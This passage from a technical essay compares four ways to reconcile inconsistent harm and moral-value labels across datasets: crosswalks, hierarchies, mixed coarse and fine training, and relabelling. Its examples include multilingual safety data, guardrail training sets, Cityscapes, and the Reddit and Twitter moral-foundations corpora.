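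Comparing definitions takes much less time than rereading texts, but the number of comparisons grows quickly as schemes are added. Ten schemes with ten categories each produce 4,500 pairs of categories from different schemes. Mapping all ten schemes to a shared list of six categories takes only 600 comparisons, but it reveals less about how the original categories relate. Two labels that are both narrower than "hate speech" could mean the same thing or not overlap at all.

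None of the five relations can express partial overlap between two categories, which is common in practice. A crosswalk also compares written definitions, which annotators don't always follow. Its main limitation is that it doesn't relabel any items, so it can record that "fairness" is broader than "equality" but can't show which fairness texts are about equality.

### A crosswalk for Hausa, Swahili and French

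Onuoha and colleagues needed a shared list of harms to compare safety data in three languages. The at least ten schemes they found included a three-level scale for hate, a yes-or-no label for offensiveness, a set of eight toxicity ratings and a hierarchy of twelve hazards. They mapped these to six categories: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. They followed three rules:

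- A label maps to a category only if its definition in the source paper fits. A similar name is not enough.
- A label that covers two categories goes under both, with a note. For instance, "offensive" in one Hausa dataset covers both hate speech and harassment.
- A label that fits none of the six stays outside the framework. This applied to a set of Swahili tests, partly from Kenya's AI safety institute, of whether AI agents commit fraud or leak sensitive information.

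Leaving a label outside the framework keeps people from overestimating what was covered. For example, someone who heard that a national institute had tested AI safety in Swahili might assume the tests covered hate speech or self-harm, even if they didn't.

The six coarse categories revealed gaps that the original labels would have hidden. French and Swahili each had data originally written in the language for four of the six harms, while Hausa had it for only two. Neither Swahili nor Hausa had such data on self-harm or sexual content. Swahili had it on misinformation, from a dataset about an election, but French didn't. Coarse labels worked well here because the question was which broad harms the data covered at all.

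Some of the mappings are debatable. The published summary lists one jailbreak benchmark's "harassment/discrimination" label under hate speech but not under harassment. Because Onuoha and colleagues kept the original categories, a reader who disagrees can recount. Their table has one row for each language in each dataset, which is enough detail for an audit. Anyone pooling the actual texts would have to keep the original label on every item.

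The audit also suggests a way to test a crosswalk against annotators' behaviour. Several Swahili datasets contain the same tweets labelled under different schemes, and Onuoha and colleagues propose using them to measure how much judgments of harm depend on the taxonomy. Suppose one dataset labels 100 of the shared tweets "hateful", and another labels 95 of those 100 "abusive", along with 305 other shared tweets. In practice, "hateful" is then narrower than "abusive", regardless of how the two are defined. If the second dataset had labelled only ten others "abusive", the two categories would match closely. If it had labelled only half of the hateful tweets "abusive", they would overlap only partly.

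### Hierarchies that keep the fine label

A hierarchy stores the fine label with each item and uses a separate table to list the broader categories that label belongs to. A program then computes the coarse label when an analyst asks for it. A comment stored as "equality" can count towards "fairness" in one report and remain separate in another. The table can also hold several groupings at once, which suits values such as hedonism that have no single obvious parent category. Yeste and Rosso derived their eight overlapping categories in this way, although gating by them didn't reliably help.

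A project can have a detailed hierarchy and still release only the coarse labels. For *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 1.5 million training items for guardrails that judge images, requests about images and replies to those requests. Their taxonomy has 15 harm categories and 55 subcategories. To find suitable images, they had language models write more than 8,480 keyword phrases and scene descriptions, each belonging to a subcategory. A program then matched each candidate image to the closest description and gave it that description's subcategory and parent category.

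The released harm labels are the 15 parent categories. The team's construction records also include the subcategory and the matching description, but someone with only the released labels can't recover either. If all 55 subcategories were equally common, the parent label would leave at least 1.9 bits of uncertainty about the subcategory.

The finer labels may be less accurate than the broad ones. An image-matching program assigned them, and when people reviewed 4,500 items and judged 94.3% correct, they were checking whether each item fit its broad category. A developer can still publish such labels in a separate column marked as automatic matches, so users can ignore or check them.

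Wang and colleagues kept much more detail about how severe a harm was. They used three existing guardrails to classify each request and reply. One used the labels "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", and the other two used only "safe" and "unsafe", which gave twelve possible combinations. The team grouped these into five levels based on how often each combination was truly unsafe in data with known correct labels. The share of requests that were unsafe rose from 2.7% at the lowest level to 55.8% at the middle level and 96.5% at the highest. A single yes-or-no label would have hidden that requests at the middle level were about as likely to be safe as unsafe.

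The training records keep all three original answers beside the five-level label, so another developer can group the answers differently. The team also used the answers to train small add-ons that imitate each guardrail, which it couldn't have done with the five levels alone. With the largest model, the add-ons agreed with the guardrails they imitated 81–90% of the time.

Fine labels can also improve coarse predictions. In the same project, models trained on five levels of severity detected unsafe content better than models trained on two, even when tested only on whether content was unsafe. This result concerns severity, so it is only indirect evidence about separate kinds of harm. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) explains why the benefit isn't guaranteed. Training on fine labels penalises both choosing the wrong group and choosing the wrong category within the right group.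 If the features that separate the fine categories also help to separate the groups, the extra penalty does little harm and can improve coarse predictions. Otherwise, the model may become worse at identifying the group. A developer who has stored the fine labels can try training on either fine or coarse labels.

A hierarchy causes the most difficulty when annotators first label the data, because they have to learn finer categories and will disagree more often. Where fine labels already exist, as in the Reddit corpus, keeping them takes almost no extra work. For preference data, developers can also use the stored label as an input to an objective-conditioned reward model.

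### Training on fine and coarse labels together

Some datasets in a pool will have only coarse labels, but a classifier for the fine categories can still learn from them. For each item, the training program adds up the probabilities of all the fine categories that its label could stand for. The penalty is

loss = −ln Σ p(f)

where the sum covers every fine category f under the item's label. Suppose a classifier gives a "fairness" tweet a probability of 0.5 for equality, 0.2 for proportionality and 0.3 for everything else. The loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. For an item with a fine label, the sum has only one term, so the formula becomes the ordinary one.

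*Multi-domain semantic segmentation with overlapping labels* (Bevandić, Oršić and colleagues, 2021) used this loss to combine datasets of street scenes and other images. *Learning from Indirect Observations* (Zhang, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2019) derived it from a general method for learning when the true label is hidden. No published study seems to have tested it on labels for values or harms.

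The "fairness" tweet trains the classifier to give equality and proportionality a combined probability above 0.7, but provides no evidence about how to divide that total. If the classifier had given 0.2 to equality and 0.5 to proportionality, the loss would still have been 0.36. *Fine-grained Classes and How to Find Them* (2024) makes the point using gradients, which measure how fast the loss changes. A small increase in either probability lowers the loss at the same rate, here 1/0.7, or about 1.43 per unit of probability.

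If an annotator had given the tweet the fine label "proportionality", the loss would be −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Of this, 0.36 is for giving fairness too low a probability and 1.25 is for favouring the wrong kind of fairness. With the coarse label, the loss includes only the 0.36.

Training on the coarse label can also change the split for no good reason. A classifier computes a raw score for each category, then converts the scores into probabilities. Bevandić and colleagues show that the loss gives the largest increase to the score of whichever fine category is already ahead. In the example, a training step of size one adds 0.21 to the score for equality and 0.09 to the score for proportionality. The odds of equality over proportionality rise from 2.5 to about 2.8, although nobody has labelled the tweet as being about equality. Over thousands of tweets, the classifier could become confident in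 what began as a weak guess.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much a classifier learns with and without other evidence. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, into four groups: large vehicles, small vehicles, wild animals and domestic animals.

| Labels used in training | Accuracy on the ten classes |
|---|---|
| 60,000 coarse labels | 38.7% |
| 60,000 coarse labels and 10,000 fine labels | 90.1% |
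| 60,000 coarse labels and 60,000 labels naming one wrong class | 88.4% |
| 60,000 fine labels | 93.1% |

A classifier that always found the right group and guessed within it would score 40%, so the model trained on coarse labels alone apparently learned nothing about the fine classes. Adding fine labels for a sixth as many pictures brought its score within about three points of full supervision. The experiment doesn't include a model trained only on the 10,000 fine labels, so it can't show how much the coarse labels contributed.

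The labeling method in the third row could make annotation easier. Each picture had a label naming one class it did not belong to, such as "not a frog". When a merged harm category has several members, an annotator may find it easier to rule one out than to choose the right one. This saves no effort when a category has only two members, such as equality and proportionality, because ruling out one means choosing the other.

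### Coarse labels that divide the data differently

Two sets of coarse labels can sometimes reveal a fine category that neither of them names. Bevandić and colleagues tested this with Cityscapes, a dataset of street pictures in which every pixel has a label. In half of the training pictures, they merged cars, trucks and buses into "four-wheeled vehicle". In the other half, they merged cars, bicycles and motorcycles into "personal vehicle". No training picture had the label "car". The table shows how well the predicted areas overlapped the true ones, with 100 as a perfect score.

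| Treatment of the merged labels | Cars | Average of all 19 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0 | 58.7 |
| Every label kept as a separate class for each half | 91.1 | 67.6 |
| Only identical labels combined | 92.4 | 71.4 |
| Probabilities summed under each merged label | 93.6 | 74.3 |
| No merging (original labels) | 94.4 | 76.2 |

Cars were the only vehicles that fitted both merged labels, so the model could learn what they looked like. If both halves had merged cars with trucks and buses, the data would have contained no evidence for separating the three. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning from Coarse Labels* (2021) examines this requirement mathematically. The fine categories can be learned only if the mixture of groupings preserves enough information about them, and a single division into large sets does not.

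A developer using this method first needs a set of fine categories that don't overlap. Bevandić and colleagues build this set by comparing the sources' categories. If two categories are equal, they become one. If one contains the other, the remainder becomes a new category. If they partly overlap, three categories replace them, one for the shared part and one for each remainder. For example, pickup trucks need their own category because one dataset puts them under "truck", another under "car" and a third under "van".

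The list of categories can grow too long to be practical. One dataset labelled car windows as part of the car, while another labelled whatever was visible through the glass. Resolving that difference would have nearly doubled the number of categories, so the team treated the two "car" labels as equal. The final list for seven datasets had 192 categories, compared with 311 if every dataset had kept its own. Summing the probabilities also helped less on real combinations of datasets than in the Cityscapes experiment. In two such tests, it changed scores by −0.1 to 1.5 points compared with the simpler alternatives.

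Zhang and colleagues assume that the coarse label depends only on the true fine category, which may not hold for value and harm data. If annotators applied "fairness" to angry complaints about desert but missed calm ones, the classifier would learn that calm complaints aren't about desert. The loss may also work badly for catch-all labels such as "other harm". In earlier research on finding objects in pictures, it didn't help when the coarse label was "background", which could contain any unlabelled object.

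Texts can also have several labels at once, so the label probabilities needn't add up to one. A developer can then use the chance that at least one fine label applies. If equality has a probability of 0.5 and proportionality 0.2, and the two are independent, that chance is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6, which gives a loss of 0.51. Texts without the coarse label are more informative in this version, because a tweet without "fairness" is a negative example for both equality and proportionality if annotators reliably applied the label to both kinds of text.

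### Relabelling everything under one scheme

Relabelling means writing new definitions and having people or models apply them to every text in the pool. It is the only one of the four methods that can add a distinction no source recorded. It also removes conflicts between definitions, at least in principle.

The obvious drawback is time. If three people spend 30 seconds each on every text, 1,000 texts take 25 hours of work and the whole Twitter corpus takes nearly 880. Language models are much faster, but they often disagree, and Mo and colleagues still needed people to judge more than a third of GuardZoo.

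The work of relabelling can also lead teams to use fewer categories. An image project called MSeg relabelled parts of seven datasets to fit one scheme, but it left out 100 categories to keep the work manageable. Bevandić and colleagues trained the same kind of model on the original labels with the summed loss. On the 194 categories that MSeg kept, the average scores were almost equal, at 48.9 with the original labels and 48.7 with MSeg's. On each dataset's full list of categories, the averages were 47.5 with the original labels and 42.1 with MSeg's. Relabelling therefore brought little benefit on the categories MSeg kept, and the model trained on MSeg's labels couldn't recognise the ones it dropped. Labelling an image's pixels takes far more work than labelling a tweet, so a text project might not need to drop categories.

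Relabelling with a single model creates a less obvious problem, because its labels replace the judgments of several groups of annotators. Suppose someone used the Reddit-trained BERT classifiers to split 1,000 fairness tweets, half about equality and half about proportionality. If the classifiers found 56% of the equality tweets and 33% of the proportionality tweets, as they did on Reddit, and made no false identifications, they would find 280 equality tweets and 165 proportionality tweets. The new labels would suggest that people appeal to equality far more often than to proportionality, when the difference came entirely from the classifiers.

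Using several models reduces this risk only if the team keeps the conflicting labels. Wang and colleagues used two models to label images and discarded every image whose labels conflicted. That probably removed many of the borderline cases that are most important for training a guardrail. For requests and replies, they kept the conflicting labels and used them to define the middle levels of severity.

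Relabelling can also settle a question that the sources left open for good reason. In the dispute over whether "white men are trash" is hate speech, a single new label would make the data consistent by choosing one side. Keeping the source labels alongside the new one lets later users see that a choice was made.

### Applying the methods to Reddit and Twitter

The table compares the four methods, all of which could contribute to a better merge of the two moral foundations corpora.

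| Method | Work required | Benefit | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk with source labels | Comparing definitions | Shows which categories match and how well | Can't split a coarse label |
| Hierarchy | Fine labels from annotators and a table of parents | Allows any grouping later | Doesn't help where only coarse labels exist |
| Mixed training | A crosswalk and enough fine labels | Uses every item at the level of detail it has | May learn an arbitrary split; untested on values and harms |
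| Relabelling | Reading the texts again | Adds missing distinctions | Slow, and replaces several definitions with one |

A crosswalk would immediately show that the two corpora differ in more than one way.

| Reddit label | Twitter label | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Care (virtue); harm (vice) | The Reddit label is broader than either |
| Equality | Fairness (virtue); cheating (vice) | Partly overlaps both |
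| Proportionality | Fairness (virtue); cheating (vice) | Partly overlaps both |
| Thin morality | None | No counterpart |

Each corpus records a distinction that the other lacks, so neither scheme is finer overall. Merging both into a single "fairness" category, as the Mformer team did, removes both distinctions. The entry for thin morality would also include a warning not to treat those comments as non-moral.

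The next step is to keep the Reddit labels unchanged and compute "fairness" only for comparisons that need it. Ideally, the file would also store each annotator's choices, so that users can decide whether to count votes before or after combining the two categories.

Mixed training could then use both corpora without guessing. Under the rules for overlapping categories, fairness would have four parts: equality upheld, equality violated, desert upheld and desert violated. A tweet labelled "cheating" could be either equality violated or desert violated, and a Reddit comment labelled "equality" could be either equality upheld or equality violated. No text in either corpus has one of these four labels, but each corpus supplies half of the distinction, much as the two halves of Cityscapes did for cars. The MoralBERT team used a sentiment tool to supply the half missing from the Reddit labels, but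 the summed loss might make that unnecessary.

This approach may not work as well here as it did for cars. Twitter annotators seem to have applied "fairness" to general protests against injustice, so the list needs another category for texts about neither equality nor desert. Without it, the loss would push every fairness tweet towards one of those two. The evidence for separating equality from desert would also come only from Reddit, and the Reddit-trained classifiers missed most of the fairness tweets. A model might learn how Reddit users talk about desert and apply that poorly to protest hashtags.

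Relabelling a sample of tweets would address both problems with modest effort. About 400 randomly chosen fairness tweets are enough to estimate the share that concern equality to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. Three readers could label them in about ten hours, and should be able to choose both principles or neither. They should also read some tweets without a fairness label.

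A developer could use half of the relabelled tweets for training and the other half for testing. They could then compare a model trained only on Reddit's fine labels, one also trained on the coarse Twitter labels, and one trained on both plus the training half of the relabelled tweets. Each model would need separate scores for equality and proportionality. If the coarse tweets don't improve either score, the developer can leave them out, and the original labels in both corpora will remain intact.
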